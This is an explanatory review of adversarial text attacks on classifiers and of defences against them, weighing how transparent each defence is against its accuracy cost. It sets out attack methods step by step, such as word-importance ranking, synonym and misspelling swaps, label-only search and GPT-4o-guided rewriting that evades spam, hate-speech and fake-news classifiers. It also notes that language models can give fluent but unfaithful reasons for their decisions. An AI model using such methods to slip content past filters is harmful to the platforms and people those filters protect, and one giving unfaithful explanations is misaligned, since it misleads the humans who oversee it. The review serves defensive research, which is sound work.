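# Transparent defences against adversarial text attacks and what they cost in accuracy

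## How text attacks work and how defences are scored

An adversarial text attack is a small change to a piece of writing, such as a typo or a synonym, that preserves the meaning for a reader but causes a text classifier to mislabel it. Text classifiers include spam filters, detectors of abusive comments, and systems that label reviews as positive or negative. Researchers have built many defences, some of which retrain the classifier while others flag or undo suspicious changes. Many of these defences don't show which words the attacker changed or why they flagged an input. A defence is transparent if a person can inspect its rule, the evidence for its decisions, or both. Experiments can test whether transparent defences protect less well than others or make more mistakes on ordinary text, but the results depend heavily on the attack and the choice of score.

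### What a text classifier computes

A text classifier is a function F that takes a text and returns one label from a fixed list. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Each token then gets an embedding, a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text. Words used in similar ways have similar embeddings. Many older classifiers keep a fixed dictionary and give every word outside it the same "unknown" embedding. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that one misspelling is then enough to stop the model from using anything it has learned about a word.

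Most current classifiers are transformers, the family that includes BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A transformer passes the embeddings through a stack of layers, each of which applies attention. For every token, attention computes weights for the other tokens and mixes in their numbers in those proportions. The numbers for "bank" therefore depend on whether "river" or "loan" is nearby. A final step converts the result into a probability for each class, written P(y|x) for class y and text x, and the classifier chooses the most probable class as the label. To cause a wrong label, an attacker only has to make some other class more probable than the correct one.

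### What counts as an adversarial example

The idea came from image recognition, where an adversarial image is x′ = x + Δx, with the change Δx smaller than some bound ε and F(x′) ≠ F(x). Gao and colleagues give two reasons why this definition does not carry over to text. Text consists of symbols, which cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, and there is no agreed measure of the distance between two texts. They instead use edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one text into the other. This suits typos but is a poor measure of changes in meaning, since deleting the three letters of "not" can reverse what a sentence means.

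Later work mostly bounds similarity of meaning instead. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require two things of an adversarial example X_adv made from a text X:

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

Here Sim is a score between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest similarity the experimenter will accept. The attacker starts from a text that the model labels correctly, so a changed label is a wrong one. To compute Sim, most attacks run the original and altered texts through a second neural network, often Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, and compare the two resulting vectors. Some researchers add further conditions. For example, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) rules out misspellings because a spell-checker in front of the classifier would remove them.

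The definition is weak because it relies on a network, rather than a human reader, to judge whether an altered text has kept its meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, asked three annotators to judge the sentiment of original and altered reviews from three datasets. The annotators agreed with the true label on 90 to 96% of the originals but on only 79 to 85% of the altered texts. The experiment had therefore counted some texts as successful attacks even though they had lost the meaning they were supposed to keep, and a classifier that changes its label on such a text may not be wrong. Character changes seem to do less damage. In *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018), human readers correctly recognised 94.9% of the adversarial texts.

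### A word substitution attack, step by step

Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba (2023) give an example in *Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)*. A BERT model trained on restaurant reviews labels "The Fish N Chips are excellent" as positive, but replacing "excellent" with "first-class" flips the label to negative.

To find such a swap the attacker does not need to look inside the model. In the usual setting the attacker has black-box access, meaning the right to submit texts and see the outputs, here including the probabilities. The attack begins by scoring word importance. It deletes each word w in turn and records how far the probability of the correct class y falls:

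I(w) = P(y|x) − P(y|x without w)

In the restaurant review, "excellent" would presumably rank first, since nothing else in the sentence expresses an opinion. To find replacements, Jin and colleagues take up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings tuned to synonyms. They discard those with a different part of speech and those that lower the whole sentence's similarity to the original below ε, then submit each remaining version to the classifier. If any version flips the label, the attack keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct class and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

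The ranking matters because there are too many altered versions of a text to test them all. A text with N words and M substitutes for each has (M+1)^N − 1 altered versions (Yoo and Qi, 2021, *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*). For the six words of the restaurant review, with ten substitutes each, that is 1,771,560 versions, whereas the ranked search needs fewer than 70 queries. On film reviews averaging 215 words, Jin and colleagues needed 1,134 queries per review against BERT and changed about 6% of the words.

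Changing one word is often enough to flip a classifier's prediction. When Ren and colleagues changed "funny" to "laughable" in a favourable film review, an older type of neural network went from 97% confidence that the review was positive to 75% confidence that it was negative.

Many commercial services return only a label, without the probabilities that the ranking relies on. The attack in *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a heavily altered text that already fools the model, then tries to improve it by sampling other substitutions. It keeps a tally of the positions where a change coincides with a wrong label, and uses this tally instead of the importance score.

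### The attacks and datasets that recur

Seven attacks turn up again and again in experiments on defences.

- DeepWordBug, from Gao and colleagues, misspells the most important words by swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting a letter, so that "Artist" becomes "Artsit".
- TextBugger mixes misspellings with word replacements, and also splits words with a space or uses look-alike characters such as 0 for o. In 2018 it fooled Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial services on every IMDB film review in the test.
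- PWWS, from Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and orders the swaps by combining each word's importance with the drop in probability that its best synonym causes.
- TextFooler is the attack of Jin and colleagues whose steps appear above.
- BERT-Attack, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, introduced, takes its replacements from BERT's own predictions for each position, so that they fit the surrounding sentence.
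- BAE, from Garg and Ramakrishnan, also draws on BERT, but hides the word first and can insert new words beside the important ones as well as replace them.
- A2T, from Yoo and Qi, ranks words by gradients (the model's internal sensitivities), which takes a single pass forward and back through the network. It attacked 1,000 film reviews in 5,988 seconds where TextFooler took 17,268.

Most experimenters use existing code for these attacks. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) provides an open library that can run any of 16 published attacks with a few lines of code, which makes results easier to compare and attacks easier to launch.

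Most of the test texts come from four datasets. The table gives the median text length in each (from Sabir and colleagues) and BERT's accuracy before and after the TextFooler attack (from Jin and colleagues, who did not test SST-2).

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Median length in words | BERT, clean | BERT, under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2 | 161 | 90.9% | 13.6% |
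| Yelp | Customer reviews, chiefly of restaurants | 2 | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% |
| AG News | News items by topic | 4 | 44 | 94.2% | 12.5% |
| SST-2 | Short extracts from film reviews | 2 | 16 | – | – |

With two classes, random guessing would get half the texts right. The attacked model does far worse because the attacker searches for a version of each text that the model misclassifies.

### How exposed current models are

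BERT is small by today's standards, but closely related models still do much of the routine text classification, and they remain easy to attack. Tuck and Verma (2025) report in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* that attacks on transformers often have success rates above 90%.

The evidence for large general-purpose language models is mixed. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B to classify spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news. Unguided edits (typos, synonyms, blind paraphrases) almost never worked, with success rates from 0 to 1.15%. When GPT-4o was both attacker and classifier, guided rewriting with feedback after each failed attempt succeeded 25 to 97% of the time, depending on the task and the version of the attack. Some of the successes look doubtful, because the simpler version of the attack often cut spam messages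 down to fragments when used against Llama-3-70B, and the automatic similarity check still passed them.

Word swaps still matter. Guo and colleagues attacked six models, including BERT, LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o, using only synonyms, and report better results than earlier attacks that use only the model's output label. Their swaps probably work where others failed because the search uses the model's earlier answers to choose each one. Swaps don't always need such a search, though. Earlier work found that randomly chosen synonyms and reordered words caused failures even in fact-checkers built on modern language models, and *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) includes them among its baseline attacks. Odd wording may make it harder for a fact-checker to find the evidence it usually needs before it can label a claim. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B both date from 2024,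 so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of the strongest models now in use.

### Scores for the classifier

The target model is the classifier that the attacker tries to fool. Suppose it labels C of N test texts correctly before the attack, and S of those C are still correct afterwards. Three scores follow:

- Clean accuracy = C / N
- Accuracy under attack = S / N
- Attack success rate = (C − S) / C

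To score a defence, the experimenter computes all three measures with the defence switched on. Clean accuracy then shows how much accuracy the defence loses on ordinary text, and the other two show how well it protects against attacks.

Papers calculate the attack success rate with different denominators. TextFooler cut accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%, so it succeeded on 85% of the texts the model had originally classified correctly (77.3 / 90.9). *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by all the test texts, including those the model got wrong from the start, which would give 77% for the same experiment. The rate also depends on how similar the altered text must be to the original. Yoo and Qi attribute their fairly low success rates to strict limits on what the attack may change, so a low rate can result from a constrained attack as well as from a strong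 defence.

Experimenters also differ in which texts they keep for testing. Sabir and colleagues replace suspicious words before the target model labels the text, and they test these repairs on adversarial examples that have already fooled the model. The undefended model therefore scores zero on that set, so a rise from zero is not directly comparable with a rise from 13.6%. These examples also come from an attacker who knew nothing of the defence. An adaptive attack, which is designed with the defence in mind, is a harder test.

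### Scores for a detector

Some defences include a detector, which decides whether someone has tampered with an input. The detector can flag an adversarial text (a true positive, TP) or miss it (a false negative, FN), and it can flag a clean text (a false positive, FP) or let it through (a true negative, TN).

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of adversarial texts that the detector catches
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real
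- False alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of clean texts that the detector wrongly flags
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- Balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2
- Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The last of these, MCC, is the correlation between the detector's flags and the truth. It runs from −1 for a detector that is always wrong, through 0 for random guessing, to 1 for a perfect detector. Sabir and colleagues chose their detector by MCC because their clean and adversarial sets differed in size, and accuracy can be high when one class is much larger, even if the detector misses every example of the smaller class.

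Recall, the false alarm rate and balanced accuracy do not depend on how common attacks are, but the other scores depend on it strongly. For example, suppose a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false alarm rate runs on a million texts, of which 1,000 are adversarial. It catches 950 of the adversarial texts but also flags 49,950 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. On a laboratory set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

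| Score | 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial texts | A million texts, one in a thousand adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 95% | 1.9% |
| F1 | 95% | 3.7% |
| MCC | 0.90 | 0.13 |

Published tests are much closer to the left-hand column. Tuck and Verma train their detector on balanced sets, and Sabir and colleagues assembled 27,188 adversarial texts against BERT from IMDB alone, more than the 25,000 reviews in that dataset's test set. Such a test can't show how many alarms would be real in a working spam filter, because that depends on how often people attack the filter. In the million-text example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real at the same recall.

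False alarms also take up the time of whoever reviews them. If the system repairs every text it flags, it rewrites 49,950 ordinary texts before the classifier labels them, and each rewrite could make the classifier mislabel a text it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

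## What makes a defence opaque or transparent

Researchers who study text attacks use "black box" in two senses. An attacker has black-box access if they can see a model's outputs but not its weights. A defence is a black box if a person cannot tell why it flagged a text or changed the text's label, even with the code, the weights and every intermediate number. "Opaque" here refers only to the second sense.

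Interpretability and white-box access can each occur without the other. If a spam filter blocks every message that contains a word from a fixed list, its owner can read the full rule, but a spammer who sees only which messages arrive has black-box access. Google published BERT's weights, so an attacker can download and study them, but reading them does not reveal why "first-class" changes a restaurant review's classification to negative. The defender often has more access than the attacker. *Alert-ME* (Sabir, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a reworked version of the IT-DT paper, assumes a defender who knows everything about the classifier's internals, while many attacks need only its outputs.

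### Four things a person might inspect

The word "transparent" is just as loose, because a defence has several parts that a person might want to inspect.

- The rule turns an input into a decision. "Replace every word that occurs fewer than ten times in the training data" is a rule that a person can read, apply by hand and use to predict what the defence will do next.
- The evidence for one decision might be a list of suspicious words with their scores and replacements. A person can have this without the rule. A detector may mark "first-class" as suspicious and give no hint of how it would treat "top-notch".
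- The target model may itself be readable, for instance if it is a list of words with one weight each. A person can then see which words an attacker could exploit.
- A guarantee is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the model's answer, and a defence that comes with one is a certified defence. A person can check the proof without understanding the classifier.

Whether a defence is transparent, in the sense defined at the start, depends only on its rule and its evidence. A readable target model does not make an unreadable detector in front of it easier to understand. Some defences, however, consist of building a readable classifier, and in those cases the classifier's rule is the defence's rule. A guarantee limits what an attacker can achieve but does not explain individual decisions.

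Transparency also comes in degrees. Most people could check a rule with one threshold in a minute, whereas a decision tree with thirty branches might take an afternoon. Transparency depends on the available tools too, since a better method for reading neural networks could make an opaque defence transparent without changing its weights.

### Hard cases

A defence can be opaque even when its code is published. The code shows how the developers trained the defence and what it computes, but if the defence is a neural network, its behaviour depends on millions of learned values. An outsider can usefully rerun the experiments and search for failures, but cannot read the rule the defence follows. Rerunning the experiments may also prove difficult or impossible. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) report in *Don’t Retrain, Just Rewrite* that they could not run the existing implementation of DISP,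 a well-known defence, and Sabir and colleagues had trouble reproducing it because it needed so much memory.

Detectors that use word importance are harder to classify as opaque or transparent. *Alert-ME* uses a boosted-tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Its inputs are statistics about the importance scores in a text, such as their mean, skewness and entropy. Every input has a definition and every tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, so a patient person could trace a decision by hand. But the sum of many trees has no short description, which makes the rule opaque in practice, and few analysts have any intuition about the skewness of an attention map. Tuck and Verma's GPS detector is similar. It masks the most important words, measures how far the text's embedding moves, and gives the measurements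 to a trained model. It is hard to explain how the model weighs these measurements, although the measurements themselves are easy to explain.

A certificate can prove that a label is stable without explaining it. For example, a certificate might show that changing any two words of a review cannot alter its label, "positive". It does not identify the words that made the review positive or show that the label is right, because the same certificate would work for a mislabelled review. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), a paper on certified defences, counts the certificate of any mislabelled text as zero. Without that rule, a classifier that consistently gave the wrong label would look robust.

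The last case is a defence that gives its reasons in fluent prose. A language model might flag the restaurant review and add that "first-class" is an odd way to describe fish and chips. This reason is evidence only if it is faithful, meaning that the odd wording drove the decision. The model generates the reason as it does any other text, so it can give a plausible reason for a decision that had another cause. One check is to replace "first-class" with the original "excellent" and see whether the model still flags the review. If it does, the odd wording was at most part of the cause. A defence whose reasons regularly fail such checks is opaque, even if the reasons read well.

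### Adversarial training

Most defences are opaque because they consist of learned numbers, and adversarial training is the clearest example. It trains the classifier on attacked texts with their correct labels. Formally, it looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(F_θ(x′), y) ]

Here S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may use, and the loss L is large when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability. The attacker picks the altered text with the highest loss (the inner maximum), and the defender adjusts the weights to reduce that loss (the outer minimum), so that even the worst text gets the right label.

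Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, because a text has too many altered versions. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, describe two common shortcuts. One replaces a word with the synonym that raises the loss most and adds the result to the training data. The other treats a word and its synonyms as the corners of a region in embedding space and searches it for points that are hard to classify. With the second shortcut, even the training examples are unreadable, because most points in the region are not the embedding of any word.

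The outer step is where the defence disappears into the model. After each attacked text, training updates the weights by

θ ← θ − η ∇L(F_θ(x′), y)

where η is a small step size and the gradient ∇L has one entry for every weight. BERT's standard version has about 110 million weights, and a single attacked review can nudge nearly all of them. In a classifier with one weight per word, a person could watch the weights of "excellent" and "first-class" move closer together. In a transformer, the layers above the embeddings process every word with the same weights, so the lesson that these two words are interchangeable has no location of its own. It overlaps with everything else the model has learned.

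The only practical way to find out what adversarial training achieved is to attack the model again. Gupta and colleagues attacked a BERT model trained on SST-2, a dataset of short film-review extracts. They report the share of initially correct texts that survive an attack, which equals 100% minus the attack success rate. With adversarial training, the share surviving TextFooler rose only from 4.8% to 5.7%, and the share surviving TextBugger fell from 31.3% to 23.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 88.4%. A developer could not have discovered the weaker protection against TextBugger by inspecting the weights. Gupta and colleagues were comparing adversarial training with their own method, and other versions of the training may do better.

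### A trained judge for each word

DISP, short for "learning to discriminate perturbations", repairs the text before it reaches the classifier and leaves the classifier unchanged. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022) describes it as a framework that recognises and replaces altered words. One network, the discriminator, predicts whether each token has been altered. For each suspicious token, a second network estimates the original word's embedding from the context, and DISP inserts a word whose embedding is close to that estimate. In the restaurant review, it might flag "first-class" and replace it with "excellent".

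A person can compare the two versions of the text to see what DISP changed, but not why the discriminator marked a particular word. It may have marked "first-class" because the word is rare, because it fits the sentence badly, or because similar words often appeared as replacements in the training attacks. A discriminator that has only memorised the patterns of one attack will probably fail against the next, and its output on the current attack doesn't reveal this weakness.

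### Distances between texts

Another family of defences examines the text as a whole instead of individual words. A classifier turns each text into a list of numbers, which gives its position in a space with hundreds of dimensions. If ordinary texts cluster in some regions of this space, an adversarial text may lie outside them, so these defences check whether a text's position is unusual.

Liu and colleagues adapted one such detector from image recognition. It measures local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which depends on the distances r₁ to r_k from a text to its k nearest neighbours:

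LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ ln(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹

A text's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is high when its nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, as they would be for a text in an empty gap between clusters. With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID is about 1.7, while with neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is about 12.5. The standard BERT model has twelve layers, each with its own representation of the text, so every text gets twelve scores. A trained detector then uses these scores to decide whether the text is adversarial.

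Their second detector, MDRE, assumes that an attack pushes a text out of the region of its true class and into the region of another. The altered text should then be unusually far from the training texts that share its new label. MDRE measures the distance to the nearest of these with several language models and trains a detector on the distances.

Both formulas fit on one line, but an analyst who asks why the detector flagged a review gets a list of distances. The list doesn't show which word moved the text or what distance would be normal at layer seven. MDRE could at least display the training review that is nearest by the model's measure, but that still wouldn't show where the text was altered.

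VinAI's *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) uses the same idea for repair. Its defence, TMD, first trains a generative network to produce embeddings that resemble those of natural texts. The set of embeddings the network can produce, called a manifold, approximates the region where embeddings of ordinary texts lie. When a new text arrives, TMD computes its embedding, searches for a nearby point on the manifold, and gives that point to the classifier in place of the original embedding.

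VinAI tested the idea behind TMD with a control. Adversarial texts lay clearly further from the manifold than ordinary ones, but texts with the same proportion of words randomly replaced by synonyms did not, so the distance came from the attacker's choice of words. On AG News, TMD improved BERT's accuracy under attack by an average of 23% but slightly reduced its clean accuracy. It is also the hardest of these repairs to inspect, because it repairs a list of numbers and produces no corrected sentence to read.

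### Learned rewriting

ATINTER, the method of Gupta and colleagues, does produce a corrected sentence. It places a second language model, T5, between the user and the classifier and trains it to undo attacks. An attack such as TextFooler changes a text x in steps, through x̂₁ and x̂₂ to a final version x̂_k that fools the classifier. Gupta and colleagues saved every step and trained the rewriter T so that

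T(x̂_i) = x for every step i, and T(x) = x

The second condition trains the rewriter to leave ordinary texts unchanged. In one example, an attacker had changed "an already thin story" to "an already lean story", and BERT classified the criticism as praise. After the rewriter restored "thin", BERT labelled the review correctly.

The protection is substantial, and accuracy on ordinary text falls only slightly. The table shows the results against TextFooler. Survival is again measured as a share of the texts that the model labelled correctly before the attack.

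| Dataset | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, ATINTER | Survival, undefended | Survival, ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% | 92.0% | 4.8% | 24.0% |
| AG News | 94.9% | 94.7% | 18.2% | 73.0% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 83.5% | 83.0% | 1.1% | 16.1% |

An ATINTER rewriter trained only on film reviews even helped with news, raising survival on AG News from 18.2% to 30.8%. The network must therefore have learned something about attacks that applies beyond one subject, though it is hard to tell what. A person can compare the input and output and see that "lean" became "thin", but the rule behind the change is spread over the 220 million weights of the T5 model. Users have to run ATINTER to find out whether it will correct the next suspicious word or damage a harmless one.

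### Proofs that bound the attacker

Unlike the methods above, certified defences provide a proof that also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. This proof, called a certificate, shows that F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in B(x), the set of permitted altered versions of a text x.

Interval bounds are one way to obtain a certificate. The defender lists the permitted synonyms of each word and finds the smallest and largest value that each number in the embedding can take across those synonyms. The method then carries these ranges through the network. If an input lies between l and u, multiplying it by a positive weight w gives a result between wl and wu, and a negative weight swaps the two ends. The certificate holds if, at the last layer, the lowest possible score of the predicted class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class.

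The ranges are always valid but usually too wide, because the method ignores how the numbers depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. This excess width grows from layer to layer, and Zeng and colleagues say these loose bounds make the method hard to apply to models as large as BERT.

They also object that the defender has to know in advance which synonyms the attacker will use. The same objection applies to SAFER, a certified defence that classifies many randomly reworded copies of a text and takes a vote. Gupta and colleagues found that on one set of film reviews SAFER raised clean accuracy from 84.2% to 85.5% but lowered the share of texts surviving TextFooler from 10.7% to 3.7%. TextFooler chooses its own synonyms, and SAFER's proof covers only the words on SAFER's list.

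RanMASK, the method of Zeng and colleagues, needs no list. It hides randomly chosen words, classifies what is left, repeats this many times, and returns the most common label. In their example, an attacker has changed "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie". With two words hidden at a time, one copy reads "I ___ like ___ movie" and another "I truly ___ this ___". The classifier labels three of five copies positive, one negative and one neutral, so the final answer is positive.

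To see when the vote is safe, suppose the text has h words, each copy leaves k of them visible, and the attacker may change d. The chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(h−d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Let p be the share of copies of the original text that receive label c, and let β be the same share among only those copies that show at least one of the d positions. Zeng and colleagues prove that the attacker cannot change the outcome if

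p − βΔ > 0.5

The product βΔ is the share of votes for c that the attacker could affect. If the remaining votes for c are still a majority, the label cannot change, whatever the new words are.

For example, if 90% of the words in a 40-word news item are hidden, each copy shows four words. If 85% of the copies are labelled "sports" and β is also 85%, changing four words gives a Δ of about 0.36 and a left side of 0.55, so the certificate holds. Changing five words raises Δ to 0.43 and lowers the left side to 0.49, so the certificate fails.

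Testing every possible copy would take too long, so Zeng and colleagues estimate the shares from random samples. The certificate therefore holds with high probability, not certainty. They could certify the label of more than half of the texts in AG News against any change to five words, and in SST-2 against any change to two.

Because the certificate covers "any change", it applies to misspellings and synonyms but also to replacing "excellent" with "terrible", where the label ought to change. The certificate can therefore guarantee that the classifier mislabels some of the altered texts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they call the number of edits a syntactic stand-in for similarity of meaning.

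The procedure is partly transparent. Anyone can understand a majority vote, and a person could compare copies that received different labels to see which visible words made the difference. But each vote comes from a network that is no easier to interpret than it was without the defence.

### What the proofs cost on ordinary text

The example also shows why certificates reduce accuracy. The mask must hide all the changed words in most of the copies, so it has to hide most of the text and leave the classifier only fragments. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that RanMASK's clean accuracy on AG News was 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden and 91.1% with 90% hidden. Only the higher rate raised the typical certificate to five words.

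Huang and colleagues tried to reduce this loss of accuracy by deleting words instead of masking them, which also extends the proof to attackers who insert or remove words. Their method, AdaptDel, deletes a larger share of longer texts, on the reasoning that these tolerate more noise before accuracy falls. In their main IMDB setting, it keeps about 23 words of any review that is longer than average. The table compares AdaptDel with RanMASK and with an undefended RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Both defences mask or delete about 90% of the words.

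| Dataset | Undefended | RanMASK | AdaptDel | Average edits certified by AdaptDel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five star ratings | 69.3% | 57.2% | 57.0% | 1.0 |
| IMDB | 93.5% | 86.9% | 88.0% | 2.9 |
| SpamAssassin, spam emails | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 6.3 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 99.2% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 5.7 |

Huang and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as little to none, which is fair when AdaptDel is compared with earlier certified defences. Compared with no defence, the loss ranges from 0.3 points on spam to 12.3 points on star ratings. Spam probably contains many signs that it is spam, whereas the difference between three stars and four can depend on a single phrase. The loss also depends on the deletion rate. At a minimum rate of 50%, AdaptDel reached 94.6% on IMDB, slightly better than the undefended model, but certified only 0.3 edits on average. At a minimum rate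 of 95%, it certified 4.3 edits, but clean accuracy fell to 85.3%.

Researchers have since applied the voting idea to other systems. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank search results, and *CluCERT* (2025) applies a similar vote to large language models, replacing the masked words with words of similar meaning. The idea is easy to apply to new systems because the proof treats the model as a function from texts to answers and does not depend on how the model works inside. For the same reason, the proof cannot make the model easier to understand.

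### What the benchmarks reward

Researchers also have little reason to choose readable defences. Gupta and colleagues write that an ideal defence should keep its accuracy on ordinary text, stop attacks, and transfer to other models and datasets. They score defences by clean accuracy, how well they hold up under attack, and the number of queries the attacker needs. Huang and colleagues measure clean accuracy and the size of the certified region. None of these scores depends on whether people can understand the defence.

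Gupta and colleagues trained rewriters of different sizes on SST-2. Average survival over five attacks rose from 21.9% with 60 million weights to 45.9% with 3 billion, while clean accuracy stayed around 92%. A researcher who wants the best results will therefore choose the larger network.

Accuracy is also much easier to measure than transparency. Researchers can use an open library to run a standard attack on any classifier and get a percentage, but they have no equally simple test of whether an explanation is faithful or helps an analyst. Even Sabir and colleagues, who make transparency a central aim, report F1 scores, balanced accuracy and running times first.

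### Were earlier defences black boxes?

In the IT-DT paper, Sabir and colleagues criticise earlier defences as black boxes. Many of them are, but whether a defence counts as one depends heavily on the definition, as the paper's own comparison table shows. Only IT-DT and DISP are marked as methods that "provide interpretability". FGWS (frequency-guided word substitution) is not, although it simply replaces rare words with more common synonyms and flags the text if the classifier's confidence then drops too far.

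That cross is hard to justify, because a person can read the whole FGWS rule, look up the word frequencies and list the replaced words. Liu and colleagues also describe the method as rule-based. The table below shows what a person can inspect in each defence. It has no column for the target model because that is usually BERT or a similar network, which is unreadable in every case.

| Defence | Readable rule | Evidence for one decision | Guarantee |
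|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | No | None | No |
| DISP | No | Suspicious words and their replacements | No |
| LID and MDRE | No | Distances, but no words | No |
| TMD | No | None in readable form | No |
| ATINTER | No | The rewritten text | No |
| Interval bounds | No | None | Yes, for listed synonyms |
| RanMASK | Only the vote | Masked copies and their labels | Yes, with high probability |
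| FGWS | Yes | Rare words and their replacements | No |

Perhaps the row in IT-DT records whether a method points out the altered words to a user. That would explain the tick for DISP, but FGWS should then have one too, as should TextShield, a defence that selects words by their importance scores and replaces them. The table also lists FGWS as not transforming the text, although the paper's review of earlier work describes it as recovering the original example.

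*Alert-ME* makes a narrower and better argument. Its comparison table has no row for interpretability. It complains of unreadable features in detectors that rely on the outputs of a network's last layers, but criticises FGWS instead for depending on a well-chosen threshold to perform well. This objection is reasonable, and readers can check it because the threshold is visible.

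## The case for defences that people can inspect

Transparency earns a defence nothing on the usual benchmarks, so the case for it has to rest on something else. Mosca (2024), in *Explainable AI for the Human-Centric Development of NLP Models*, gives the general motive: if people can't understand how a language system reaches its decisions, they struggle to control it or to hold anyone accountable for its mistakes. Applied to text attacks, the argument has four premises:

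1. An operator who sees which words triggered an alarm can respond better than one who sees only the alarm.
2. People who can inspect a defence can find its failures before an attacker does.
3. The traces that an attack leaves in a text help to identify its source.
4. A platform that blocks someone's post or message owes that person a reason.

Any of these could be true without the others, and they call for different kinds of transparency.

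### Acting on an alarm

Suppose a detector flags a restaurant review in which "first-class" has replaced "excellent". An operator who sees only the flag can obey it or ignore it. If the screen also shows the suspicious word and a proposed replacement, the operator can release the review because "first-class" looks like an ordinary choice, restore "excellent" and rerun the classifier, or block the sender because the same odd swap appears in fifty other reviews. Highlighting also exposes changes that are easy to miss, such as a 0 in place of an o. This is a reason to show the evidence for each decision, since with only a readable rule the operator would have to work out by hand which words triggered it.

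Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, calculate how much an explanation could help at best. Let R_∅ be the average payoff of someone who picks the best single action and applies it to every case, and R_X the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees each input X and draws every correct inference from it. The most that an explanation can add is

Δ = R_X − R_∅

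They also prove that the ideal decision-maker gains nothing from the explanation, because a program computed it from the input and the prediction, which the decision-maker already has. Explanations can only help people use information they already have.

In a million texts, the detector in the earlier example raised 50,900 alarms, of which 950 were real. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an operator who releases every flagged text is right 98.1% of the time, and no explanation can add more than 1.9 points. But if letting an attack through is fifty times as bad as blocking an ordinary text, and blocking an ordinary text counts as one unit of harm, releasing every flagged text does 47,500 units of harm and blocking them all does 49,950. Evidence that helps the operator tell attacks from ordinary texts could then prevent a great deal of harm.

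The main objection is that people may instead find the highlighted words persuasive and accept the machine's output more often, including when it is wrong.

### Experiments on human decisions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,626 people in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. In two of the three tasks, which resemble reviewing text alarms, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive. They had help from a classifier that showed its answer, its confidence and, for some participants, highlights on the words that had influenced it most. The third task used law school admission test questions. In earlier experiments the AI had usually been far more accurate than the people, so people could do well by copying it. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person.

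On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the classifier's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the predicted label. No style of explanation improved accuracy significantly more than the confidence score did on any task, even when a person had written or selected the explanations. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong. On book reviews, the highlights instead improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes unaided.

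Fluent written explanations have similar problems. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of that increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

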